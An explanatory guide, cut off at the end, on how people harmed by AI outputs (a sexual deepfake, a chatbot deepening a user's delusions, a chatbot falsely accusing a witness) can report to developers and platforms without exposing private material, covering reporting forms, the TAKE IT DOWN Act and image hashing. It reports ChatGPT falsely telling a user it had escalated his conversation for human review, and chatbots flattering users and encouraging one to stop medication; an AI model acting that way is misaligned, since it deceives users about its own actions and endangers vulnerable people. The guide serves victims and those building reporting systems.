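# Reporting AI harms to developers without exposing private material

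## What a harm report must do and what it can expose

A harm report is a message telling an AI system's developers that one of its outputs has hurt someone. The sender may be the affected person or someone acting on their behalf. An affected person is anyone the output harmed, whether or not they ever used the system. Medicine and aviation have had similar reporting systems for decades. With AI outputs, the evidence is often private, and sometimes it is the same material that caused the harm. A woman who wants a fake nude of herself taken down must either show someone the picture or find a way to report it without showing it.

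Three invented cases cover most of the ground.

Ingrid is a dental nurse. Someone uploads a photograph of her at a cousin's wedding to an app that generates nude images, then posts the result on a forum. A friend sends her the link. She has never used the app, and she suspects a former partner did it.

Owen's brother Rhys has spent seven weeks talking to a companion chatbot, which has encouraged his belief that his psychiatrist is poisoning him. Rhys has stopped taking his lithium. Owen has photographed eleven screens of the conversation. The several thousand other messages are in Rhys's account.

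Colette kept the books at a school where the head teacher stole money, and she testified at the trial. A prospective employer who types her name into a general-purpose chatbot gets the false answer that a court convicted her of the theft.

Rhys is a user and Owen is a user's relative, while Ingrid and Colette never used the systems that harmed them. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) says that anyone designing a reporting system must choose whether to accept reports from users only, from users and those close to them, or from non-users as well. A "report" button inside the companion app would serve only Rhys, who currently sees nothing wrong. Relatives may also lack the evidence. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* (2025), the estate in that suit alleges that OpenAI,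 the company behind ChatGPT, refuses to provide the full chat logs.

The companies also have different roles. A developer trains a model and can change it. A deployer offers a product built on a model, which another company may have trained. A hosting platform stores and displays copies of what the model produced. Ingrid's case involves all three: the developer of the image model, the company running the app, and the forum. Rhys's companion app runs on a model that the app's maker rents from a developer, and no platform hosts the output. Colette's chatbot comes from the company that trained it, so that company is both developer and deployer.

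Companies can sometimes find these harms by searching their own records. But Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes a period when OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of psychological distress. According to Raicu, an internet ethicist at Santa Clara University, OpenAI had estimated by October 2025 that about 0.07% of its 800 million weekly users, or roughly 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. This count cannot separate people the chatbot made worse from those who were ill anyway, but a brother may know the difference. A search for distressed users would also miss Ingrid and Colette, because they are not users.

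### What leaks, and to whom

A harm report can expose the content itself, such as Ingrid's picture, or Rhys's diagnosis and what he said about his marriage. It can also expose the reporter's identity and other people in the material, such as the cousin standing next to Ingrid in the original photograph and the psychiatrist Rhys names, neither of whom has consented. Finally, it can reveal that someone made a report. If the forum notifies the uploader of a complaint, Ingrid's former partner learns that she has found the picture, even though the report hasn't leaked any of it.

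Many people keep this sort of abuse to themselves. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) reports a survey of more than 16,000 adults in ten countries about intimate images that someone had taken, made, shared or threatened to share without consent. Among those with such an experience, 38.8% had reported it to an agency, the police or a platform, and 30.9% had told nobody. One Danish respondent wrote that she was embarrassed and didn't want others to see the image, while other respondents doubted that reporting would help. Digitally altered images were the least common form of abuse in the survey, so the figures apply to Ingrid only by analogy.

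Some evidence is dangerous to send. If Ingrid had been under eighteen in the photograph, the result would count as child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in many countries, and emailing it to the developer could be a crime. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found that few warn reporters about this risk.

The people most likely to see a harm report are the recipient's own staff and contractors. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) uses leaked documents to show that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that the prompts can include sensitive personal information. These readers reportedly include hundreds of outside contractors (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*). OpenAI anonymises the chats first but acknowledges that some sensitive details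 may remain, according to *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (Tech Times UK, 2026). These were ordinary chats, not harm reports, but someone who attaches a transcript to a complaint has no obvious reason to expect fewer readers.

Courts are another audience the affected person does not control. When the family of Adam Raine sued OpenAI after his death, the company answered with what it called "difficult facts about Adam's mental health and life circumstances". It limited the sensitive evidence it quoted publicly and gave the court the chat transcripts under seal, which keeps them from the public but not from the judge or the opposing lawyers. Hackers are also a risk wherever many reports are stored together. Longpre and colleagues worry about attackers who want details of unrepaired flaws, and a store of intimate pictures would also attract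 blackmailers.

The abuser may also discover the report. In the survey by Umbach and colleagues, perpetrators were most often current or former partners, who may know a victim's passwords or share her tablet. Even perfect encryption does little for Ingrid if her former partner can open the inbox that receives the confirmation email.

### Four requirements that pull against each other

A good reporting system has to meet four requirements.

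Confidentiality means that each recipient learns only what it needs to act, and that nobody else learns anything, not even that a report exists.

Authenticity means that the recipient has grounds to believe that the system produced the output and that the reporter has the standing they claim. Colette's case shows why a developer cannot take reporters at their word. A bookkeeper who had stolen the money could send the same letter, and a developer that believed every such letter would delete true statements on request.

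To act on a report, the recipient needs enough detail to find the fault and preferably reproduce it. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the person reached it (through a website, a programming interface or another company's product) and the location, because laws differ. Most of the 12 systems ask only for the model's name, or leave the rest to a free-text box. A draft form in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) is more detailed, with fields for the deployment set-up, whether the incident affected users or non-users, and the type of harm. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel propose adding the steps that reproduce the flaw and a measure of how often the bad output appears.

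Little of this technical information is private, but non-users seldom have it. Ingrid does not know which model or version the app runs on. Longer forms also put people off. The forms in the survey had between 7 and 53 fields, and reporters wanted simple forms, while recipients wanted complete information. The reporters whom Longpre and colleagues consulted were AI and security researchers, and someone in Ingrid's position would presumably have less patience for a long form.

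The fourth requirement is that someone with the authority to act tells the reporter that the report has arrived and, later, what the recipient decided. The case of Allan Brooks, a Canadian who is now suing, shows what happens without this. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, reports that Brooks spent 300 hours in a conversation of more than a million words in which ChatGPT persuaded him that he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery. When he realised that it was false, he told the chatbot to report itself. Adler (2025), who went through the transcripts with Brooks's permission, reports in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* that ChatGPT claimed to have escalated the conversation for human review, which it cannot do. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, described the psychological harm and offered the full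 transcripts. The first replies explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and advised him to treat its answers critically. According to Milton (2026), in *Man vs. Machine*, a support worker did at some point acknowledge "a critical failure in the safeguards", in an email signed without a surname.

A developer needs a way to contact a reporter in order to reply, and contact details can identify the reporter. Longpre and Appel propose a channel through which an anonymous reporter can stay in touch while the developer investigates. Only 3 of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues compared accept anonymous reports.

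Owen's situation shows how strongly confidentiality conflicts with authenticity and detail. Suppose he begins with the most private report possible, "Your chatbot told my brother to stop taking his medicine." Nobody could identify Rhys from that, but the developer could not act on it because it could not tell whether the incident happened or what led up to it. So Owen adds his eleven photographs, with the names blacked out. They help, but anyone can fake a picture of a chat window, and eleven screens do not show how the harm built up over seven weeks as the chatbot kept returning to something Rhys had said early on. Dai and colleagues distinguish reports about a single exchange from those about a long series of exchanges, and observe that either kind may leave out what a developer would need to reproduce the problem.

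The company could settle both doubts by looking up the conversation in its records, but it would need Rhys's account name, which ties everything in those weeks to him. Owen could redact the report by replacing "lithium" with "a medicine", but that would hide why the advice was so dangerous as well as the diagnosis. An engineer testing the model with a vitamin pill might then see nothing wrong. The conversation also belongs to Rhys, who has not agreed to any of this.

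### Four things a recipient can do

How much Owen or Ingrid must reveal depends on what they want done.

A hosting platform can remove a copy of an image if it has the file's location or some means of recognising it. It doesn't need to know anything about the model. Removal is what people most often want. Among those who had reported image abuse to Umbach and colleagues, 36.3% gave taking down the imagery as a reason, slightly more than wanted the perpetrator punished. But removal doesn't stop the app from being used to make another picture.

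A deployer or developer can block an input by refusing certain requests before the model runs. The app could refuse every request to undress a photographed person, and Ingrid would only have to report that the app does this. Or it could refuse only photographs of Ingrid, but it would then have to store data about her face, which she has good reason not to give to this company in particular.

Blocking an output means checking the model's answer before anyone sees it. A filter could stop any answer that links Colette's name to the theft. To build it, the company needs her name and the false statement, so the filter becomes a record of the accusation. A crude filter would also block accurate accounts of the trial in which she was a witness.

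Finally, the developer can change the model, by training it further or going back to an older version. One person's evidence is rarely enough for this, since the developer must know that the behaviour is general and be able to test whether it has gone. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, made it flatter users and endorse their doubts and angry impulses. Users complained in public, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28, roughly a week after the complaints started. Users could report the fault without sharing their medical histories, because almost anyone could reproduce it. Dai and colleagues contrast this with accounts on Reddit, from about the same time, of people sinking into delusions over weeks of conversation. Rhys's case also developed slowly. Some of the Reddit cases had begun before the update, so the update could not fully explain them,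 nor could withdrawing it fully cure them. Dai and colleagues also speculate that separate personal stories put less pressure on a company than a mass of visibly similar complaints.

### Ways of revealing less

Several techniques, including hashing, reduce what a reporter has to reveal. A hash is a short string computed from a file, which a platform can use to recognise the file without holding a copy. A perceptual hash still works if the image is resized or slightly edited. With hashing, Ingrid could make one report instead of many. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) points out that finding and reporting an image separately on each site can re-traumatise people. It also cites a worry among people who share intimate images that hashes could be linked back to them.

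A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator should be unable to read. A program inside it could examine Rhys's whole transcript and release only its findings. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a published result. Statisticians usually meet this limit by adding random noise. A developer could then learn that about 400 people had reported the same behaviour without being sure whether Owen was one of them. Differential privacy works on totals, so it doesn't help someone like Colette, whose complaint may be the only one of its kind.

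A less technical method is to give the evidence to a trusted intermediary, such as a helpline or charity, which can pass on only what the recipient needs. Another is to use an incident database, which collects records of harms involving AI systems and can publish the pattern of harm without identifying the person.

| Case | Most useful response | Methods that could serve |
|---|---|---|
| Ingrid: sexual deepfake | Remove copies, then block the app's input | Image hash, sent directly or through a helpline; a written report naming the app, with no picture attached |
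| Owen and Rhys: long chatbot conversations | Change the model | Redacted excerpts; the full transcript examined in an enclave, if Rhys agrees; combined counts with differential privacy |
| Colette: false accusation | Block the output | The question and answer as text, with proof of identity; a database entry that leaves out her name |

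## Finding out who should receive a report

Ingrid, Owen and Colette must each first work out which company to write to. Ingrid can easily identify the forum that shows her picture, because she has the link. The app that made the picture is harder to identify, and the model inside the app is harder still.

### Tracing an output to a system

The simplest clue is a visible label, such as an app's name stamped in the corner of the picture. The label can help Ingrid identify the deployer, but anyone can crop it off, and it doesn't show whose model the app runs on.

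Some image generators also embed a provenance record in the file, using a format from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The record can name the tool that made the picture and list later edits. The tool's maker signs it cryptographically, so tampering breaks the signature. If Ingrid had the original file, she could read the record on her own computer without sending the picture to anyone. But she probably has only the copy on the forum. Many websites strip metadata from uploaded images, and screenshots don't preserve it, so she can't infer anything about the picture's origin from a missing record.

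A watermark is a pattern in the pixels that software can detect but people can't see, so it may survive a screenshot that loses the C2PA record. But a detector recognises only the watermarks it was built for. If a detector for SynthID, Google's watermark, finds nothing, the picture may still have come from a generator that doesn't use SynthID. Ingrid would also usually have to upload the picture to whoever runs the detector, so one more company would see it before she had reported anything.

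These methods work best on the products of large companies, and a fake nude may well come from somewhere else. In *Mapping the Burden*, Harlan, Jo and Crockett cite research that found nearly 35,000 publicly downloadable deepfake model variants. Someone running one of these at home can leave out every kind of marking, and no company operates that copy, so none can block its outputs. The best recipients for the victim's report are then the platforms hosting the picture.

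Looking for the source is also risky. Harlan and colleagues point out that people who search for their own images can push them higher in results and recommendations. Spyware on a victim's phone can show the searches to an abuser. So Ingrid has good reason to use the link her friend sent, on a device her former partner has never handled.

Owen and Colette at least know the names of the products. The companion app's terms or privacy policy may say which developer supplies the model. Asking the chatbot is less reliable because chatbots often misidentify themselves. Owen should start with the app's maker, which holds Rhys's account and knows which model the app used during those seven weeks. Colette needs the employer to tell her the date, the exact question and how they accessed the chatbot, since a different version might answer differently.

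### The developers' own forms

OpenAI's public form, *Report Content*, is for reporting policy violations and illegal material. It has space for links to the content "where available" and for other information. A non-user can also report a shared ChatGPT conversation, which is one that a user has made readable through a link. According to OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?*, the reporter describes the problem and chooses a reason, without signing in. OpenAI says automated systems and trained staff then review the reports.

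Colette would do better to paste the question and answer into the form as text than to send a link. The false accusation appeared in a private chat on the employer's account. The employer could create a shared link to that chat, but then anyone who had the link could read the accusation.

OpenAI has separate forms for complaints that it has broken online safety law in the UK or Australia, but both are for users, and Colette isn't one. On the Australian form, OpenAI asks people who think something is illegal to name the specific law if they can, though few people in Colette's position could. It also warns that it may be unable to act without enough information.

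Longpre and colleagues included four developer channels in their survey. Two run through Bugcrowd and HackerOne, which manage programmes for security researchers who find flaws. The developers may have other channels.

| Channel | What it accepts | Required fields | All fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Report Content | Safety incidents | 6–9 | 12–15 | No |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities | 4 | 7 | No |
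| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google, AI vulnerability programme | Vulnerabilities | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |

Security staff use "vulnerability" to mean a weakness that an attacker could exploit, and a false statement about a bookkeeper isn't one. So the only channel in the table that accepts anonymous reports is a poor fit for Colette. Google's programme is narrow even for researchers. Google defines four categories of attack through prompts, accepts reports about three, and sends complaints about content elsewhere. It does offer the public a separate route for reporting illegal content.

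Meta and X run social networks as well as offering AI tools, and their best-documented reporting forms are for posts. Between February and May 2026, Harlan and colleagues went step by step through the process of reporting intimate images on seven services, including Facebook, Instagram, X and Google Search. Meta accepts a report from the person shown as a sign that she did not consent, as long as the picture is also non-commercial and contains nudity or sexual acts. Google requires that the picture show the person nude, in a sexual act or in an intimate state, that she did not consent, and that nobody is currently paying her for it. A successful request to Google Search removes only the search result, so the page itself stays up.

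X's policy covers pictures "taken or appear to be taken" without consent and doesn't mention pictures that someone created. The gap is odd because in late 2025 X added image editing by Grok, xAI's chatbot, to its main interface, and Harlan and colleagues cite an estimate that Grok then made 3 million sexualised images within days. A woman who finds a Grok picture of herself on X can ask X to remove the post. If she also wants xAI to stop Grok from making such pictures, she should say so separately, because the moderator who deletes the post may not work on the model.

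Whichever form people use, they should keep a copy of what they send. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes a test in which OpenAI sent only one reply within two weeks and did not identify which report it was answering. Deleting a chat may not delete a complaint that quotes it, so anyone attaching private text should first check how long the company keeps reports.

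### One report for many recipients

When a flaw in ordinary software affects several companies, security researchers can turn to a coordinator, such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which contacts the companies and helps arrange a fix before the details become public. Coordinated flaw disclosure extends this practice to AI. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, the 34-author paper behind the proposal by Longpre and Appel, recommends three conventions from software security. Outside evaluators should submit flaw reports, developers should run disclosure programmes that coordinate on flaws shared by several systems, and developers should promise not to punish evaluators who act in good faith.

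A trick that works on one chatbot often works on others, which is the argument for coordinating reports across developers. Lauren McIlvenny, who directs threat analysis at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, told the university that a person who finds a problem in one product isn't checking whether other vendors have it too. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports of such problems with competitors.

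They designed their own tool, FLARE-AI, to try to fix this, after surveying the 12 systems and consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Besides Anthropic's HackerOne programme, only CERT and the AI Incident Database accept anonymous reports, and only the AI Incident Database gives guidance on CSAM. Eight systems coordinate with other organisations and nine allow public disclosure. OpenAI's Report Content form, which comes closest to what Colette needs, has none of these four features.

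A FLARE-AI report begins with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already harmed someone, whether a person with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves real or synthetic CSAM. The first two answers determine which later questions appear, and a yes to the third ends the ordinary process. Reporters must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30. FLARE-AI then produces a file that other organisations' software can read.

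By default, FLARE-AI's server keeps no copy of the report, which protects the reporter from a leak there. She can download the file without proving who she is and decide later whether to send it, but each organisation she sends it to will keep a copy under its own rules.

The site then preselects developers, coordinators and incident databases to receive the report, based on what it describes, and the reporter can change the selection. A report of a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions, is meant to circulate widely. Circulating Colette's report that way could spread the accusation to organisations that have no use for her name. She should write the report without her name, send it only to the chatbot's developer and give her name when the developer asks for it.

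When the tool was released in July, its routing was still mostly planned. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) described the release as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. For the others, the reporter got a file and a list of places to send it.

It is unclear how well the form would serve someone like Ingrid. Of the 49 experts, 14 were academic researchers and nine worked for AI developers. The rest came from incident databases, security coordinators, bug bounty companies, safety groups and policy organisations. One came from Thorn, a child-safety charity, but the list includes no one from a helpline for adults whose intimate images have been shared. In the trial sessions, security researchers reported flaws they had already found. They found some terms confusing and wanted an "unknown" option. Longpre and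 colleagues clarified the terms and added the option, which Ingrid would need more than the researchers did.

Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs. Owen could still use it to write an orderly account of his seven weeks of worry, without attaching screenshots, and then send the file to the app's maker himself. The file can't prove that the conversation happened. Ingrid's first wish is to have a picture removed, so asking the forum to take it down is a better start for her.

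### The Take It Down Act

The U.S. Congress, in the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), gave people a way to demand the removal of intimate images published without their consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. The request must be in writing and contain:

- a physical or electronic signature
- enough information for the platform to identify and find the image
- a short statement that the person shown believes in good faith that she did not consent, with any relevant details
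- contact information.

Nothing on this list requires Ingrid to send the picture. A link to the forum post should be enough. The request exposes her identity, but the Act lets an authorised person sign for her and supply the contact details. If a helpline does this, the forum's replies go to the helpline instead of an inbox that her former partner can open.

The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to remove "known identical copies". The Act does not mention cropped or recoloured copies, so Ingrid may have to report those herself. In its *TIDA Stakeholder Letter*, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, suggests that platforms use hashes to stop removed images from reappearing. It also tells platforms to give each request a number and explain any refusal, and points out that people without accounts, such as Ingrid on this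 forum, have the same protection.

The law firm ZwillGen finds it unclear what makes a request "valid". On one reading, a request only has to contain the listed information, even if that information is false. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs a US helpline for image abuse, has criticised the Act for lacking safeguards against false complaints. The Act also shields platforms from liability when they remove something in good faith, so a cautious platform will tend to delete before investigating. Harlan and colleagues favour removing an image on the reporter's word, because leaving real abuse online does far more damage than temporarily taking down a lawful picture. Their argument depends on a good appeals process, which the Act does not require.

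The Act covers only images, so it can't help Owen or Colette. The image must also be "intimate" in the legal sense. Lawyers and congressional staff told CyberScoop that a fake nude may qualify while a fake picture of the same woman in a bikini may not.

#### Does it reach the companies that make the images?

A "covered platform" must serve the public and meet one of two tests. It must either mainly provide a forum for content from users, or publish, curate, host or make available non-consensual intimate images in the regular course of its business. The forum showing Ingrid's picture easily meets the first test. Harlan and colleagues find it unclear whether the definition covers companies that build image generators but do not present themselves as hosts for other people's content.

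The FTC began enforcing the removal rules on May 19, 2026. The week before, it wrote to 15 large companies, including Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and X, but not OpenAI or Anthropic (FTC, 2026). On May 20, it warned 12 companies offering "nudify" tools that they appeared to be breaking the law by giving victims no way to request removal, and that penalties could reach $53,088 per violation.

In the FTC (2026) template for the warnings, staff write that they have "reason to believe" the recipient is a covered platform, but that the letter is not a formal determination. They set out both tests without saying which one the nudify sites meet. The second seems more likely, since undressing people in photographs is these companies' regular business. A company with a general-purpose chatbot could reply that this is not its regular business. *TAKE IT DOWN Act Explained*, an article by the law firm Traverse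 Legal, suggests looking at the product's features, since a service built around a text model might still fall under the Act if users can store and share images on it. That is plausible for a public gallery but harder to apply to a private chat, because the removal process covers images "published on the covered platform".

Even if the app is a covered platform, the Act gives Ingrid less than she wants. The app must remove her picture and identical copies from its own service, but it does not have to refuse the next person who uploads her photograph. Minnesota has tried to ban nudify technology itself, and xAI has sued to block that law. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns nudify apps but thinks the ban is far too broad and probably unconstitutional.

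#### If the platform ignores the request

The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains that Ingrid can complain to the FTC if the platform hasn't removed her image after 48 hours, or if she can't find the removal process or it doesn't work. The FTC asks which platform it is, where the image appears and what happened when she tried to have it removed. She can choose how much to say about herself, and one complaint can cover up to five images on the same platform. The FTC uses complaints to investigate platforms, so hers may help later victims more than it helps get her own image removed.

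The Act also makes publishing such images a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison when the victim is an adult. Anyone who wants the perpetrator punished can report the crime to the police. *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports a 15-year sentence for James Strahler, whose crimes involved real and AI-generated sexual images of many victims, as well as threats of violence.

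### When to use a helpline or a regulator

Ingrid could send the forum a link herself in a few minutes. A helpline is worth the extra step if she doesn't want her contact details on the request, can't bear to look at the post again, or has already been refused. But using one means another organisation learns what happened. She should ask what it records and get its agreement before naming it as her representative.

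She should also check who runs the service, because people panicking about a picture are easy to sell to. In October, the FTC (2026) announced that it was suing the operator of a service for victims of sextortion, the use of intimate images for blackmail. It accuses the operator of misleading customers into believing that it would identify the criminals and stop the attacks. A federal court has temporarily halted the operation. StopNCII, the hash service run by the UK's Revenge Porn Helpline, is free.

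Owen should first call Rhys's doctor or a crisis service, because Rhys has stopped taking lithium and developers don't handle emergencies. After that, he can report to the app's maker and, if it doesn't answer, to a regulator. In the United States, the FTC takes complaints about bad business practices in general. Owen can give the product's name, the dates, a one-line description of the advice and the company's response, and hold back the screenshots until an investigator asks for them and Rhys agrees.

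Colette has a different option if she lives in the European Union or the United Kingdom. Data protection law there gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, and she can complain to the national data protection authority if the developer refuses. She will have to identify herself, but she would have to do that with the developer anyway.

### Suspected child sexual abuse material

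Reports of suspected CSAM, including AI-generated images, must go to the designated hotline or the police. Nobody should attach the material to an ordinary report to a developer, platform, researcher or incident database. Nor should anyone take a screenshot as proof, forward the file to a friend for advice, or upload it to a watermark detector.

The reporter should give the hotline the material's web address and the name of the app or site. In the United States the hotline is the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), and in the United Kingdom it is the Internet Watch Foundation. Many other countries have their own, and the police can direct people to them. Someone who was under 18 in the picture can also use NCMEC's Take It Down service, which works from a hash of the picture.

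Longpre and colleagues class these as strict-liability cases, in which a person can commit an offence without meaning any harm. The Take It Down Act exempts people who disclose an image in good faith to report unlawful content, but only from the new offences in that Act. Existing federal law on child sexual abuse material still applies, so a worried parent who emails a picture to a developer could still be breaking that law.

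If a reporter answers yes to FLARE-AI's question about CSAM, the site directs her to the authorities and does not accept the report. This protects her, but the developer does not hear about the fault through FLARE-AI. She can ask the hotline whether it will notify the developer.

If Ingrid was 17 at her cousin's wedding, all of this applies to her, even though the picture is of her and she is now an adult. She should keep the link but not copy the image, and she should call the hotline before she contacts the forum or the app. She should do the same if she can't remember whether she had turned 18 by then.

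## Reporting an image by its hash

If Ingrid was an adult at her cousin's wedding, she can send the picture's hash to companies such as Instagram, TikTok and X, as well as asking the forum to delete the picture. She can do this through StopNCII, the Revenge Porn Helpline's hash service. SWGfL, a British online safety charity, runs both. StopNCII's *FAQ* advises people whose pictures are already online to report them to the platform first and use hashes to protect against future copies, so Ingrid should send the forum her removal request before opening a StopNCII case.

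### Opening a case

StopNCII calculates the hash from a file on the user's device. Ingrid has only a link, so she must first save the picture from the forum. According to the *Create Your Case* form, the picture must show her nude, semi-nude or in a sexual act, and she must have been over 18 in it. Fakes are acceptable, but the ordinary photographs used to make them are not, so she can't submit the wedding photograph. That rule makes sense, since a hash of the wedding photograph could also flag the cousin's own posts.

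She can select up to 20 photos or videos. Her browser calculates a hash of each one and sends only the hashes, so nobody at StopNCII can see the photos or videos. She can use a screenshot if she crops out the surrounding web page without cropping the picture itself.

Ingrid then chooses a password, which StopNCII elsewhere calls a PIN, and receives a case number. She needs both to check the case or withdraw it, and StopNCII cannot recover either. It offers to email her the case number, but writing it on paper is safer.

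StopNCII passes the hash to its partner companies, which compare it with hashes of the pictures on their own services. According to *How StopNCII.org Works*, partners remove a matching picture only if it breaks their own policy on intimate images. A moderator may therefore still look at the picture, but only at a company where someone has already posted it. Ingrid's case page may take three to five days to show any news.

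Ingrid can withdraw the whole case at any time, but not part of it, and partners that already have the hashes may keep blocking the pictures. That wouldn't bother her, but it could matter to someone who hashed the wrong file or who later decides to publish the pictures herself.

StopNCII keeps little personal data. It doesn't ask for a name or phone number. If Ingrid gives an email address, a separate platform stores it for three days. StopNCII also logs visitors' IP addresses, which identify an internet connection. It keeps them for up to 30 days but says it doesn't link them to cases. Ingrid's own device is more likely to expose her, through the browser history or the saved picture. She can delete the picture as soon as the hash exists.

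Only the person in the picture may report it to StopNCII, so a helpline can't open a case for Ingrid. StopNCII asks users to confirm that they are the person shown, but it can't check this because it never receives the picture or a name.

### Pictures of people under 18

For pictures of people who were under 18 at the time, StopNCII refers users to NCMEC's Take It Down service, which is separate from the US Act of the same name. The steps are similar. The user answers a few questions and selects a file, and her device produces a hash for participating platforms (NCMEC, 2026).

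NCMEC doesn't tell users whether a platform has found their picture, because its service is anonymous and it has no way to contact them. StopNCII avoids this problem by giving users case numbers.

Take It Down is also stricter about where the file comes from. NCMEC tells people not to download a picture in order to hash it, but to use the device that originally took it and to contact the CyberTipline if they no longer have it. This rule works for a teenager who photographed herself and sent the picture to a boyfriend, but seldom for the victim of a deepfake, because someone else made the file on another device.

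### Exact and approximate hashes

StopNCII hashes videos with MD5 and photographs with either PDQ or PhotoDNA. MD5 is a cryptographic hash, so changing a single bit of a file produces a completely different result. The MD5 hash of the letter "a" begins 0cc175b9, for example, while the hash of "c", which differs from "a" by one bit, begins 4a8a08f0. *Similarity at scale* (Cole, 2026) explains that cryptographic hashes are designed this way so that no one can learn about a file by studying its hash.

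A cryptographic hash such as MD5 matches only exact copies of a file. If a website recompresses a video, or someone trims off the first second, the hash no longer matches. StopNCII therefore suggests also hashing a few screenshots of the video, which may at least match the still image that a site displays as a preview.

PDQ and PhotoDNA are perceptual hashes, which depend on what a picture looks like, so similar pictures get similar hashes. StopNCII describes its algorithms as open source, but only PDQ and MD5 are. Microsoft owns PhotoDNA and requires users to sign a licence (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019, *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*).

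### How PDQ turns a picture into 256 bits

Facebook designed PDQ, and CSDN's *Facebook的PDQ与TMK+PDQF* reproduces its specification. The software site pkg.go.dev hosts documentation for another version of the program, which lists the steps in order.

The program first shrinks the picture to at most 512 by 512 pixels and removes the colour. It replaces the red, green and blue values of each pixel, which run from 0 to 255, with a single brightness value:

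Y = 0.299 R + 0.587 G + 0.114 B

A light brown pixel with values of 200, 100 and 50 gets a brightness of about 124. Green has the largest weight because human eyes are most sensitive to it.

The program then blurs the picture and reduces it to a grid of 64 by 64 values. Each value is an average over a small area, so moving the whole picture by a pixel or two changes the values only slightly.

PDQ then applies a discrete cosine transform, which describes the grid as a mixture of wave patterns. These range from broad patterns, such as a gradual change from light on the left to dark on the right, to fine ones, like the texture of hair. PDQ keeps 256 numbers, in a 16 by 16 grid, that measure how strongly each of the broadest patterns appears. It discards the fine detail, which resizing and compression damage most.

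Finally, the program finds the median of the 256 numbers and writes a 1 for each number above it and a 0 for each of the rest. The result is a hash of 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. Half the numbers lie above the median, so a PDQ hash has 128 ones and 128 zeros unless the picture is almost blank. PDQ also calculates a quality score so that services can ignore hashes of pictures with too little detail to recognise.

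PDQ doesn't recognise faces, so a hash of the fake can't find other pictures of Ingrid, or the same face on another body. The hash does record the broad layout of light and dark, and researchers have studied how much of a picture they can reconstruct from it.

### Deciding whether two pictures match

The Hamming distance between two hashes is the number of positions at which they differ. Take these two strings of 16 bits, which are short enough to compare by eye:

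1011 0010 0110 1001

1011 0110 0110 1000

They differ at the sixth and last positions, so the distance is 2. A service compares all 256 bits this way and treats the pictures as a match if the distance is at or below a chosen threshold. The version of PDQ on pkg.go.dev uses a default threshold of 31.

Suppose someone saves Ingrid's picture from the forum and uploads it to Instagram. The new file may be smaller and more compressed, so its MD5 hash would be different. Cole shows how far the PDQ hash of one sample picture moved after several changes of this kind:

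| Change to the picture | Bits that differ | Match at 31? |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed to 20% of its file size | 2 | Yes |
| Made 75% smaller | 10 | Yes |
| Noise added to 40% of the pixels | 14 | Yes |
| Cropped by 10 pixels | 18 | Yes |
| A different picture | 120 | No |

The specification suggests a threshold of 30 or lower, but thresholds of 30 and 31 give almost the same matches. The two hashes being compared each contain 128 ones, so every 1 that becomes a 0 must be offset by a 0 that becomes a 1, and the distance is nearly always even.

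#### The chance of a match between random hashes

Imagine two hashes with their 128 ones in random positions. If j of the ones in the first hash line up with zeros in the second, the distance is 2j. A distance of 31 or less therefore means that j is at most 15. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n. There are C(128, j) ways to choose the ones that change and C(128, j) ways to choose the zeros that replace them, out of C(256, 128) possible hashes. The probability of a match is

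P = [C(128, 0)² + C(128, 1)² + … + C(128, 15)²] / C(256, 128) ≈ 3 × 10⁻³⁸

If each bit were an independent coin toss instead, the chance of an accidental match would be about 8 × 10⁻³⁸ per comparison. A service that compared a billion uploads a day with two million hashes would make 2 × 10¹⁵ comparisons a day. At the earlier probability, it could expect about 6 × 10⁻²³ accidental matches a day, which is effectively none.

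#### Why real pictures match more often

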